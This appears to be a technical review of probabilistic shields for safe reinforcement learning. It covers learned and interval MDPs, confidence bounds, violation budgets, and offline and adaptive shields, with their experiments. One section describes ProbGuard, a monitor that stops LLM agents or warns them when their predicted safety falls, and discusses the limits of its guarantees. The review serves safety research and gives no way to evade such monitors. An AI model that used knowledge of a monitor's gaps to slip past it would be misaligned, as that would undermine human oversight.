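| Zigzag: the straight path crosses slippery tiles next to pits | Almost no difference | Shielded agents learned sooner and had fewer accidents, but results varied widely between runs |
| Shortcuts: slippery shortcuts near pits, with safer detours | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |
| Walls: the agent has to go around walls and pits, with fewer slippery tiles | Hardly any difference | Shielded agents learned sooner and had fewer accidents, with less variation |

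On the fourth zigzag map, the shielded agents reached a positive average reward after about 10,000 episodes and the unshielded ones after about 15,000. On the two largest zigzag maps, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. On the largest walls map, all 30 shielded agents had learned a reliable route after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents did not succeed consistently by the end.

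The shield helped little at first. Shielded and unshielded agents both began with an average reward of about −100 on the zigzag maps because they kept falling into pits, and the shielded agents began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 episodes. The team attributes the lower number of accidents to faster learning. Agents with a good policy rarely fall into pits, so an agent that finds such a policy sooner has fewer accidents in total. After first reaching the goal, however, the shielded agents took longer to reach it consistently, about 3,000 episodes compared with 1,000 for the unshielded agents on the fourth zigzag map.

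On the largest zigzag map, the number of accidents still differed greatly between shielded runs at the end of training. The team suspects that some of the learned MDPs did not capture enough of what mattered for safety, but left a closer investigation to later work. The explanation is plausible because the path on this map runs right beside the pits, where a small error in a probability can change which actions the shield allows. On the walls maps, the slippery tiles are farther from the best route, and the results varied less.

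In the shortcut worlds, the agents found safe routes without help. The team attributes this to the pits being farther from the best paths than in the zigzag worlds.

The shield's benefit also depended on the size of the learned model. On the three smallest walls maps, the final MDPs had slightly more states than the map had tiles, so the shield's model was no simpler than the agent's own table. From the fourth map on, the MDP had fewer states than the map had tiles and the shield helped, with a larger benefit as this difference grew. The team expects this to favour the method in larger environments, where safety may depend on only a small part of what the agent sees, but it has not tested this with neural networks.

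### No guarantee from finite data

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* states that the method gives no guarantee for a model learned from any finite number of episodes. Mao and colleagues prove only that, as the amount of data goes to infinity, IOALERGIA finds the right states and transitions, and both the estimated transition probabilities and the resulting probabilities of meeting a specification approach their true values.

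It also requires every action to occur infinitely often in the data. Shielded training does not meet this condition, because the shield blocks some actions and the agent explores less over time. In the experiments, the share of random moves fell from 40% to about 2% over 30,000 episodes.

The observations must also distinguish between all the states that an action can lead to from a given state. Reducing the data to terrain and neighbouring pits breaks this condition. IOALERGIA then uses the agent's history to tell the states apart, which is one reason some learned MDPs were larger than the map.

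The error can be large. In the original paper, Mao and colleagues learned models of a three-reel slot machine where the player chooses which reel to spin. In one version, the second reel had two kinds of bar that looked the same. After a bar on each of the first two reels, the third reel showed another bar with probability 5% if the second reel held one kind and 30% if it held the other. The learned models, built from up to five million recorded symbols, gave a probability between 3% and 7%, though they predicted the overall chances of winning well. If a third bar were an accident, a shield using these models with a 10% limit would allow a spin with a 30% risk.

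The algorithm worked well when the observations identified the state. It recovered all 437 states of the smallest slot machine from about 23,000 sequences and all 1,727 states of the largest from about 72,000. But every state's label included the symbols on all three reels and the number of spins, so the algorithm had few difficult decisions about which states to merge.

### Active learning

Unlike IOALERGIA, which learns from whatever data the agent produces, an active learning algorithm chooses its own experiments. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata by asking questions. In Angluin's algorithm, a teacher says whether a given string belongs to the unknown language and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and gives a counterexample if it is not. Nobody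 can answer such questions exactly for a random system, so the adapted algorithm replaces the teacher with tests, which require only the ability to reset the system, perform an action and observe the result.

The algorithm keeps a table in which each row is a trace, each column is a sequence of further inputs, and each cell counts the outputs that followed. In the paper's example, a faulty coffee machine delivers coffee with probability 0.8 after a coin and a press of the button, and otherwise resets itself. The algorithm merges rows into one state if their traces end in the same output and their cells are statistically similar, using the same Hoeffding margins as IOALERGIA.

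A useful additional rule for safety is to keep two rows apart if both cells have enough samples and an output has occurred in one but never in the other. In the example with 10,000 trials and 20 trials, the algorithm would then not merge the two tiles. The rule also causes more false splits. With a slip probability of 1%, if two cells each hold 50 samples from the same tile, there is about a 48% chance that one contains a slip and the other does not.

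The algorithm also looks for its own errors in several ways:

- It repeats traces that it has seen only rarely.
- It sends actions with too few samples to a special "chaos" state and normally continues until no action leads there.
- It steers the system towards randomly chosen states of the current model, with random inputs along the way, and looks for outputs that the model rules out.
- It compares all stored traces with the model's probabilities.

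The published shielding algorithm has no rule for an observation that the model does not contain. Here, such an observation is a counterexample, and the learning algorithm adds the trace to its table and repeats the trace to get better estimates.

In their experiments, Tappler and colleagues learned more accurate models than IOALERGIA did from about the same amount of data. They also prove that the learned model becomes correct with probability one as the data grow, for a simplified version of the algorithm that tests with random inputs. As with IOALERGIA, the proof does not give the number of samples needed.

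Active learning is hard to combine with shielding because it deliberately tries rare actions, which on a slippery floor include moves into the lava. Such moves are acceptable in a simulator or on a test rig, but the shield is supposed to prevent them on the real robot. The 2022 paper mentions closer integration with active learning as future work.

### Markov chains for language-model agents

In related work on agents controlled by a large language model, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain, an MDP without a choice of actions. The chain models the agent and its environment together, so it predicts what will happen if the agent behaves as usual, whereas the safety value assumes the safest choices after the next action. If the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

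The learning step is simpler than IOALERGIA because the states are fixed in advance. An expert writes a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each possible combination of answers is a state. The program then counts transitions. If it saw n_ij transitions from state i to state j among n_i transitions out of i, and if k_i transitions from i are possible at all, the estimate is

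(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

Adding one to each transition count, known as Laplace smoothing, gives every possible transition some probability even if it never occurred in the data. The expert also has to say which transitions are possible.

Wang and colleagues give a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the predicted probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε (here an error margin, not the significance parameter of IOALERGIA). The proof bounds the error of each transition probability, then multiplies it by a conditioning number B, which measures how much such errors can grow over a long run. The number of samples required grows with B². For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks in their tests, with B between 1 and 481, needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. In a driving simulator, the vehicle almost always stays in the same abstract state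 from one step to the next, so B was between 10 million and 100 million, which made the number of samples required impractical.

For driving, they therefore omit the smoothing and accept a guarantee about only one specification, which needs 185 to 1,016 traces. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 traces to estimate one probability to within 0.1.

Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per scenario in their experiments, which is below all these requirements, so the guarantee does not apply to the models they tested. Hoeffding's margin for 30 trials is about 25 percentage points. They chose the small number to see whether the monitor would be useful anyway.

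Wang and colleagues' monitor reduced unsafe behaviour in a simulated household agent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With warnings at a threshold of θ = 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and completion to 10.4%. In the driving tests, which used a conventional driving system, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives at θ = 0.3 but raised them on 75% of safe drives at θ = 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the strict threshold and partly to estimation error.

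The PAC guarantee also assumes that the expert's statements contain everything that matters for the future. Wang and colleagues note that it does not cover errors from a poor choice of statements. The warnings are also meant to change the agent's behaviour, but the program learns the chain from earlier traces and does not update it while the monitor runs. After a warning, the agent may no longer behave as the chain describes.

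## Shields with confidence intervals around unknown probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from the data and base their shield on the worst values in those ranges. IOALERGIA uses point estimates instead. The shield is strict when there are few trials, because the ranges are wide, and it allows more as additional data narrow them. The designers supply the states and actions, so the method learns only the probabilities from data, whereas IOALERGIA also learns the states.

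### Interval MDPs and robust MDPs

An interval MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. Suppose an engineer tries to move the robot off the ice 100 times and it slides into the lava 10 times. The 95% interval for the slip probability, by the method described below, runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The interval MDP represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1 for each action.

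A robust MDP is more general than an interval MDP because it allows any set of distributions for each state and action. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents an algorithm that handles many shapes of set besides intervals, such as all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate.

A robust MDP can be treated as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks a distribution over next states from the set. This adversary is weaker than the one in Alshiekh and colleagues' game, which picks the next state directly. The robust MDP's adversary cannot, for example, make a slide on the ice more likely than 17.6%.

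### From counts to intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method (1934). Suppose an outcome occurred k times in n trials, and the interval may miss the true probability with a chance of at most τ. The upper bound is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of τ/2. The lower bound is the probability at which k or more occurrences would have a chance of τ/2. If k is 0, the lower bound is 0, and if k equals n, the upper bound is 1. All other bounds are quantiles of beta distributions, which standard statistics software can compute.

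For an outcome that never occurred, the upper bound has a simple form. The chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to τ/2 gives

upper bound = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

If τ = 5% and the robot has left a dry tile 100 times without touching the lava, the model must still allow for a lava risk of up to 3.6%.

This holds for one transition. A model with 1,000 transitions has 1,000 intervals, and if each has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, about 50 of them could be wrong. The shield needs all of them to be right. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the errors are related. Each interval therefore gets a thousandth of the permitted error, so τ falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, and the upper bound after 100 clean trials rises from 3.6% to about 10%.

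| Trials without the outcome | Clopper–Pearson, one transition | Clopper–Pearson, 5% shared among 1,000 transitions | Hoeffding, 5% shared among 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% | 73% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

For rare outcomes, which matter most for safety, the Clopper–Pearson bound shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of trials, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of that number. The Clopper–Pearson bound also grows slowly as the allowed error probability is split among more transitions, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. One of the team's test environments is a grid of 225 tiles with five actions. If each action can lead to at most five tiles, there are about 5,600 transitions, and the bound for an outcome that never occurred in 100 trials is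 11.6%. If any tile might follow any other, there are about 253,000 transitions, and the bound is 14.9%.

Better statistical methods could reduce the number of trials further. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) improved the intervals used in a related kind of algorithm, which then needed up to a hundred times fewer samples.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

The 10% bound applies to every transition that the engineer has not ruled out. Suppose the engineer does not know the transition graph and has tried each move on the dry row 100 times without an accident. In the worst case, each of the five moves on the long route still ends in the lava with probability 3.6%, which adds up to a risk of 17% for the route. With the error shared among 1,000 transitions, the risk is 41%. An agent that has to keep moving indefinitely would be certain to have an accident in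 this worst-case model, whatever it did, so no shield could meet a limit on the risk of a whole run, even though the dry row is actually safe. More trials reduce the bound but never bring it to zero.

The engineer can avoid this by knowing the graph in advance or by assuming a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. Under this assumption, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all outcomes seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left for any other outcome, so the program can rule out all the others within the permitted error.

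If an action has always had the same outcome and τ is 0.00005, this takes 101 trials for p_min = 10% and 1,055 trials for p_min = 1%. Actions with random outcomes need more trials, because each outcome's lower bound is below its true probability. If an agent slips on an ice tile in exactly 10% of trials, a p_min of 10% requires more than 600 trials.

If p_min is too high, the method can rule out a real danger. For example, an engineer might assume 1% when a dry tile has a slip probability of 0.1%. There is a 35% chance that 1,055 trials include no slip, in which case the program would remove the slip transition from the model and the shield would treat the tile as harmless.

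### The origin in statistical model checking

This way of estimating a model comes from statistical model checking, which simulates many runs of a system to estimate, with a confidence bound, how likely it is to meet a specification. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm for computing the highest probability of reaching a goal in a system with unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm counts transitions and gives each one its own margin, splitting the permitted error probability among them. It also assumes a minimum transition probability. The algorithm gives any of an action's probability left unassigned after subtracting the margins the worst possible value when computing a lower bound on success, and the best possible value when computing an upper bound.

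In their example, an action leads either to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 50%. An earlier method with a PAC guarantee would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update. Their method can bound the chance of success after five trials, of which one reached the goal and four reached the dead end. Hoeffding's margin for five trials at 90% confidence is 48 percentage points, so the probability of the dead end is at least 80 − 48 = 32%, and the chance of success is at most 68%. After 500 trials, the interval for the chance of success is about 45% to 55%.

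Their program recomputes the intervals as data come in, so it allots half of the permitted error to the first computation, a quarter to the second and so on, which keeps the total within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the model only once, so they do not need to divide the error this way.

Ashok and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know how many outcomes each action can have. They ran 16 test problems for 30 minutes each. With this knowledge, the final range for the success probability was narrower than one percentage point in 15 problems. With only a minimum probability, the range was narrower than ten points in six problems, and the program learned nothing in another five.

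### Computing the worst case

From the interval model, the shield's program computes a worst-case risk β(s) for every state, the probability of ever violating the specification if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst:

β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of the largest Σ P(s′) · β(s′) that any distribution P in the set for s and a allows.

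This is the recursion for the safety value, with risks in place of safety, no limit on the horizon and an extra maximum for the adversary. With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. The program first assigns each next state its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability from the most dangerous state to the least, giving each state no more than its upper bound allows.

On the slippery floor, suppose the engineer knows the graph and that every ice tile has the same probability of a slide, so only that probability is unknown. The table shows the risk when 10% of trials ended in a slide.

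| Trials on ice | Upper bound for one slip | Worst-case risk of crossing both ice tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| Exact model | 10% | 19% |

The adversary may choose a different distribution for each state and action, and may change it on each visit. In the real environment, the probabilities are fixed and often related, as when every ghost in Pac-Man follows the same rules. The worst case is therefore more pessimistic than necessary given the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept this because finding the best policy is NP-hard in general if the distributions in different states depend on each other.

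Instead of computing β exactly, the program may use any values that do not increase anywhere when it applies the recursion once more, because such values are never below the true worst-case risk. Stopping the computation early with such values makes the shield stricter but not less safe.

For specifications about sequences of events, the program first adds an automaton that tracks progress towards a violation. In one test, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a "medic" tile within ten steps and remain on such a tile for one more. The automaton has 22 states, so the shield's model of the 225 tiles has 4,950 states.

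### The violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of a whole run, not only of each action, by giving each run a violation budget. The budget starts at p, the accepted probability of a violation, and the shield updates it after every step. When the agent chooses an action, the shield assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's new budget must be at least its worst-case risk β, and the expected new budget must not exceed the current one, whichever distribution the adversary picks. An unsafe state always requires a budget of 1.

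Suppose p is 25% and the upper bound for a slip is 12%, as after 1,000 trials. The agent steps onto the first ice tile with its budget intact. It then moves back to the dry row, which uses up to 12% × 1 of the budget for the possible slide. If v is the budget after a safe return, 0.12 + 0.88 · v may be at most 0.25, so v is 14.8%, which is more than the 12% needed to step onto the ice again. After a second safe return, 3.2% remains, and the shield keeps the agent off the ice for the rest of the run. The agent could instead use the 25% to cross both ice tiles, which takes 22.6%.

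With a risk limit of 20%, the agent cannot always cross the ice, because crossing has a 22.6% risk. The shield restricts the probabilities of actions, so the agent may still cross with probability 89% and take the dry route otherwise, since 89% of 22.6% is about 20%. The limit then holds on average over the random choice of route at the start, but a run that goes onto the ice has a higher risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if β is exact, the budget and the random choices let the shield admit every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the model. They say the only earlier shield for robust MDPs was safe but overly strict.

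Their software uses a simplified version. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, chooses two actions and how to mix them. The software then adds the same margin to the worst-case risk of every possible next state, using the largest margin that fits the budget. This avoids searching all possible assignments but can block some safe policies.

### What the safety theorem covers

They prove (Theorem 3) that every policy that obeys the shield violates the specification with probability at most p in the real environment, provided that all true probabilities lie within the learned intervals. With the overall confidence set to 95%, this condition holds with probability at least 95%. The guarantee applies during and after training.

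The guarantee involves two probabilities. The limit p applies to single runs, so if p is 5%, 1,000 training episodes may include about 50 accidents without breaking the guarantee. The 95% confidence level applies to the data. In up to 5% of cases, the trials are so unrepresentative that an interval misses the true value, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about any run with that shield. Intervals probably miss in far fewer than 5% of cases, because Clopper–Pearson intervals and the union bound are both conservative. A slightly wrong interval for a harmless transition also would not make the shield unsafe.

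The theorem also assumes that the environment does not change and that the abstraction is sound. In a sound abstraction, all real states in a group have the same actions and safety status, and each action leads from them to the other groups with the same probabilities. Confidence intervals do not protect against an unsound abstraction, because they narrow around the average transition probabilities of the mixed states.

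### How much reward the shield can cost

Theorem 4 bounds the reward that an agent loses because the shield knows only intervals. Suppose rewards lie between −Z and Z per step, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The loss compared with the best safe policy for the true model is then at most 2Z/(1 − γ), the largest conceivable difference between two policies, times

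ε + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ),

where T may be any number of steps. The terms are:

- ε is the cost of using an approximate β and is 0 if β is exact.
- η is the largest total variation distance between the true distribution for an action and any distribution in its set. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.
- Δ is the largest difference between the worst-case risk in the learned model and the lowest achievable risk in the true one.
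- κ is a safety reserve. Some policy must keep even its worst-case risk at least κ below p.

The proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to the policy with the reserve. The loss from switching is at most γᵀ. Over the T steps, the learned model may overstate the risk by up to Tη, so the cautious policy is mixed in often enough to offset this, which determines the fraction.

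As the number of trials grows, η and Δ go to zero, and so does the loss if β is exact. For realistic amounts of data, the bound is weak. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.1, and ε and Δ set to zero, the loss is limited to about 9% of the largest possible difference when η is 0.01%, about 41% when η is 0.1%, and about 90% when η is 1%. For an ice tile with a 10% slip risk and the error probability split across 1,000 transitions, the Clopper–Pearson margin is still nearly one percentage point after 20,000 trials.

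For undiscounted rewards, the theorem uses the longest expected time until a run ends or becomes permanently safe. The general formula for this time gives more than 10^360 steps for the 225-tile grid, so the bound is useful only with a much better estimate for the particular environment.

Unlike the safety theorem, this theorem also requires that the sequence of abstract states and actions determine the sequence of real states. The condition holds in Pac-Man, where the shield's model leaves out the coins, because his route determines which coins he has collected. It fails in one of the team's streaming environments, described below, where the shield's model leaves out a data buffer that fills and empties at random.

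### Six environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of three environments.

| Environment | What the shield's model tracks | States in that model | Accepted risk p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Buffer level and number of "fast" downloads | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming, random danger | Danger level and time | 2,222 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | Position | 225 | 50% |
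| Grid with bombs and medics | Position and progress towards a medic tile | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pac-Man | Positions and directions of Pac-Man and one ghost | 4,624 | 5% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | The same | 4,624 | 50% |

They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, set the overall confidence to 95% and trained an agent under the resulting shield. For some shields they assumed that the graph was known, and for others only that a minimum probability was known. They compared both kinds with a shield that had the exact model and with the point-estimate shield, which often missed the required safety level. They averaged the results over three random seeds and used 15 evaluation episodes to measure how often the agent met the specification.

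The robust shields reached the required safety level in the evaluations. With few samples, they were stricter than necessary and the agents earned less reward. Rewards approached those obtained with the exact model as the number of samples grew.

Sometimes no shield existed. In slippery Pac-Man, for example, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that the worst-case risk at the start exceeded the accepted 50%. With ten samples per action, an outcome that never occurred can still have a probability of 65%, even if the model has only 1,000 transitions. Shields with an unknown graph also need enough samples to rule out unseen transitions. In this game, a slip combined with an unlikely move by the ghost has a probability of around 1%. For a minimum probability of 1%, the calculation above requires more than 1,000 trials of each action, even if the action always has the same outcome.

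The evaluations can show that a shield does not fail badly, but they are too small to confirm the stricter limits. In the grid with medics, a policy with a 3% risk, three times the limit, would complete 45 episodes without a violation about 25% of the time. Three seeds are also too few to test whether the intervals hold in 95% of cases. In the first streaming environment, the intervals hardly matter for safety, because a violation depends only on how often the agent has chosen the fast download. The evidence that the shields meet the strict limits therefore comes mainly from the theorem.

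### The simulator

Sampling every state-action pair equally often requires a simulator, because the program has to place the agent in any state and try any action there, including the most dangerous ones. For Pac-Man with four moves, 20,000 samples per pair add up to about 370 million transitions. With a real robot, an engineer would have to place it on each ice tile thousands of times and let it slide into the lava in about one of every ten trials.

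The shield therefore protects the agent during training but not during the data collection before it. If the samples come from a simulator that differs from the real floor, the intervals converge to the simulator's probabilities, and the theorem holds only for the simulator. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data and refine the intervals while the agent learns.

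### A shield from a fixed log

An engineer who cannot run new trials can still learn a policy from a log of past operation, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from the log and use it to restrict which policies the learning algorithm may produce. They assume the engineer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe.

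Their intervals use Hoeffding's inequality and divide the permitted error of 10% among all transitions. The centre of each interval is a smoothed estimate, which adds a few imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the real ones. If one of 20 moves off the ice ended in a slide, and the smoothing adds four observations each for sliding and not sliding, the estimate is 5 in 28, or 18%, instead of 5%.

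The smoothing weakens the guarantee slightly, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the plain frequency. The 90% confidence therefore does not strictly apply to an interval around the smoothed estimate. With margins this wide, the difference is unlikely to matter much in practice.

The specification requires the agent to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of success after it is above 1 − θ, assuming that the agent then acts as safely as possible. By the paper's Theorem 1, with 90% confidence, every allowed action also meets this limit in the real environment. This guarantee is weaker than that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because the limit applies separately in each state and does not account for the risk the agent has already taken.

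| | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Galesloot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Equal number of simulator trials for every state and action | A fixed log |
| Intervals | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding, around a smoothed estimate |
| Overall confidence | 95% | 90% |
| Transition graph | Known, or learned with a minimum probability | Known |
| Risk limit | For the whole run | For what follows each action |
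| If the data are too poor for the limit | No shield | The shield allows the safest actions anyway |

The last row matters most where data are scarce. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the shield of Galesloot and colleagues allows the safest action and any other action whose success probability is within a margin κ of the safest action's. The agent can therefore always continue, but the limit no longer holds.

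### Where the log has no data

A log covers only the situations the previous policy encountered, so it may contain thousands of records for some actions and none for others. Hoeffding's margin grows without limit as the number of trials approaches zero. The program restricts every interval to the range from 10⁻⁸ to 1. The lower limit keeps every transition in the graph possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes (2024)*, an overview of the field, explains that the standard algorithms need such a limit so that all the models in the set share the same graph.

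If an action has never been tried, the interval for the probability of each possible next state is practically 0 to 1, so the adversary can send the agent almost certainly to the worst of them. The shield then allows the action only if even the worst possible next state is safe enough, which is almost how the game of Alshiekh and colleagues works without any probabilities. Very few trials have the same effect. In one benchmark, a frozen lake with 64 tiles where each move has about three possible outcomes, Hoeffding's margin exceeds 100 percentage points until an action has at least five trials.

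The policy also needs a rule for situations that the log hardly covers. Galesloot and colleagues build on the SPIBB algorithm, which keeps the previous policy's probability for any action that occurs in the log no more than a few times (three or seven, depending on the benchmark). SPIBB assumes that the previous policy was safe. The shielded version does not need this assumption because it first removes every blocked action from the previous policy and divides its probability equally among the allowed ones.

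The program estimates the old policy from how often each action occurred in each state of the log. In a state that the log never reached, it assumes that the old policy chose at random, so the shielded agent picks at random from the allowed actions. If the graph shows that some actions there lead only to safe states, the shield allows only those. If every action might lead to an unsafe state, none meets the limit and the fallback rule applies. All the actions then look almost equally bad, so the agent may choose any of them.

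### Four offline benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB and another offline algorithm, DUIPI, with and without the shield in four types of environment. In the frozen lake, the agent has to avoid holes on slippery ice. In Wet Chicken, it paddles a boat as close to a waterfall as it can without going over. The other environments were randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, five of them traps, and a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. The limit θ was 1% for Pac-Man and 20% for the rest. The logs came from policies that acted at random half of the time or, in Wet Chicken, 95% of the time. The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs.

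The shield helped most when the log was small. With large logs, shielded and unshielded algorithms usually ended up with similar rewards, so the shield did not stop the algorithms from learning good policies. In Pac-Man, the worst ten shielded runs were on average better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On the frozen lake, shielded agents trained on small logs rarely fell into a hole, but they did not reach the goal.

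These experiments measure safety only indirectly, through average reward. Unsafe states had negative rewards and all others had zero or more, so an agent with a negative average must have had accidents. An agent with a positive average may have had some too, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh a few accidents. The experiments therefore do not show whether the actual risk stayed below θ. In Wet Chicken, the specification also counts a run as successful once the boat reaches the edge of the waterfall, although the boat can still go over afterwards.

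In some benchmarks, the old policy with blocked actions removed performed worse as the log grew. More data narrowed the intervals and lowered the worst-case risks, so the shield allowed more actions, including some that the partly random old policy was better off without. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen the risk limit θ to suit small logs and kept it the same for all sizes. A limit loose enough to leave the agent some choice when the intervals are wide is too loose once they are narrow, so θ partly has to compensate for how conservative the intervals are.

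## A shield updated while the agent learns

The offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues doesn't change once the program has read the log. But a robot produces new data as it works, and a program could use that data to correct its probabilities and recompute the shield. Brorholt and colleagues do this while the agent trains. They assume the engineer knows the transition graph and the unsafe states but none of the probabilities, and has no simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state.

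### Traffic lights

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) had already recomputed shields for traffic lights at intervals. A controller tuned for normal traffic switches the lights, and a shield at each junction can override it. The shield's model is an MDP whose state is the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads and the controller's current command. The engineer knows which next states are possible, because only a few cars can arrive or leave within a second, but not how likely each one is.

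The program keeps a count α for every possible next state, and all counts start at the same value. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the sum of the counts for that state and action. After each observation, the program multiplies all the counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the state that occurred. In the paper's example, an action has 162 possible next states with a count of 1 each, and λ is 0.9. One observation raises the estimate for the state that occurred from 0.6% to 1.3%.

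The factor λ gradually reduces the weight of old observations. In the long run the counts for an action add up to 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.99 the estimate reflects roughly the last 100 trials. Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.3 in their main experiments, where the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate. That is acceptable for traffic, which changes quickly and where no single observation matters much, but it would be useless for estimating the risk of accidents. One slip on the ice would raise the estimated slip risk to at least 70%, and five safe moves would then lower it to about 0.2%.

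Every 500 seconds the program computes a new shield. To keep the model small, it at first counts any queue longer than three cars as three. When longer queues occur, it raises this cut-off at the next update. Computing a shield took 0.2 seconds for a cut-off of ten cars and 15 seconds for thirty.

At a simulated junction, the share of cars on one road rose to 65% of all arrivals after 500 seconds, as it might after an accident elsewhere. The controller kept giving each direction 20 seconds, and a jam formed. The shields cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They also did so in a simulation of part of Helsinki where a highway was blocked and six junctions had shields.

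These shields minimise an average cost, which combines the difference between the queues with a penalty for overriding the controller, but set no limit on the probability of an unsafe state. The results are therefore evidence that regular re-estimation lets a shield adapt to a changing environment, but not that it prevents accidents while the estimates are still poor.

### The training loop

Brorholt and colleagues add a safety limit. Their agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of the future reward for every state and action and corrects the estimate after every step. Training runs as follows:

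1. Before the first episode, and again after every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates the transition probabilities from all transitions counted so far and computes a new shield.
2. In 95% of its steps, the agent takes the action with the best estimate among those the shield allows. In the other 5%, it picks an action at random.
3. After every step, the program adds 1 to the count of the transition that occurred and updates the agent's table.

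The shield works like the offline one of Galesloot and colleagues, with a limit of 5% on the risk over the next 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield uses their fallback rule with a margin of one percentage point. The states and transitions stay fixed, whereas the program in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* relearns them in every round.

The first shield is built from the graph alone, with no data, so it treats every state the way the offline shield treats states that don't appear in the log. The agent may therefore have little protection in the first 1,000 episodes, when it has learned the least.

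### Three ways to estimate a probability

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators that *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) had described for learning models from data.

The simplest option is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, a point estimate smoothed with imaginary observations, as in the offline shield. It gives a usable number even for an untried action.

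The second estimator puts a PAC interval around the point estimate, using Hoeffding's margin and a total permitted error of 10%, as in the offline shield.

The third method, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts from a prior interval for every unknown probability, for example 0 to 100%. The prior counts as much as a certain number of trials, n. If an outcome occurred k times in N trials, the new bounds are

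lower bound = (n · old lower bound + k) / (n + N)

upper bound = (n · old upper bound + k) / (n + N).

Brorholt and colleagues set n to 10 if the observed frequencies lie within the old intervals and to 5 otherwise. After the update, the N trials become part of the prior's weight.

The table compares the three for an ice tile where 10% of the trials ended in a slide. The point estimate includes four imaginary observations of each outcome, and the LUI prior spans 0 to 100%. The PAC interval is centred on the observed frequency and divides its permitted error among 1,000 transitions.

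| Trials | Point estimate | LUI interval | PAC interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 20 | 21% | 7–40% | 0–60% |
| 100 | 13% | 9–18% | 0–32% |
| 1,000 | 10.3% | 9.9–10.9% | 3–17% |

The LUI interval shrinks much faster than the PAC interval, and too fast for the amount of data. Its width falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, while the sampling error falls only in proportion to 1/√N. After 1,000 trials processed in one update, with a true slip risk of 10%, the LUI interval contains the true value only about 40% of the time, and its upper end is below the true value about 16% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues state that only the PAC estimator gives a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data, but they use LUI by default because the PAC estimator needs so many trials.

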